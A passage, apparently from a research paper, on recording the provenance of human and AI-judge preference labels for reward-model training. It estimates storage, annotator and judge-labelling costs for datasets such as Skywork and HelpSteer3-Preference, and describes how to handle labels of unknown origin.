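| Use of the pair | Training, not the trusted target set | Weighting; audit |

No single method needs every field. For instance, Driss and colleagues' weighting does not use a label's source, but it requires knowing which pairs are in the trusted target set.

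The record also separates facts that software can log from those that someone has to report. The software can log which judge it called, the order in which it showed the responses, and that the labelling page showed annotators no suggestions. The entry "LLM tools forbidden" records only the rule, not whether the annotators followed it.

Storing the records would cost very little. At 2 kilobytes each, records for Skywork's 26 million training pairs would take up about 52 gigabytes, which would cost about a dollar a month at a monthly price of two cents per gigabyte. Keeping the judge's full written reasoning would take more space, but the expense would still be small.

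The annotators' time would cost more. If each annotator spent ten seconds per pair recording what help they used, at a wage of $20 an hour, each judgment would cost about 5.6 cents more. For the 40,476 pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference, with three judgments each, the total would be about $6,700. Lambert estimates that a human label costs a dollar or more, so the increase would be less than 6%. Recording help only when an annotator uses it would be cheaper, but an empty field could then mean that the annotator had no help or forgot to record it.

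Some fields are useful only if the developer also pays for extra labels. To correct a judge with the HelpSteer3-Preference pairs, the developer would need the judge's labels for all of them. At under a cent each, these would cost less than $405, or less than $810 if the judge labelled every pair in both orders. In the earlier example of an audit after targeted labelling, 470 random human checks would cost at least $470. Engineers would also have to build the system and maintain it as judges and instructions change, which could cost more than the storage and AI labels together.

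Developers may not be able to fill in every field for existing datasets, even if they contact the original teams, but they can record "unknown" instead of guessing. If they marked every label of unknown origin as "human", the set used to correct the judge could include labels that annotators had copied from it. Developers can leave labels marked "unknown" out of the correction and still use them for training.
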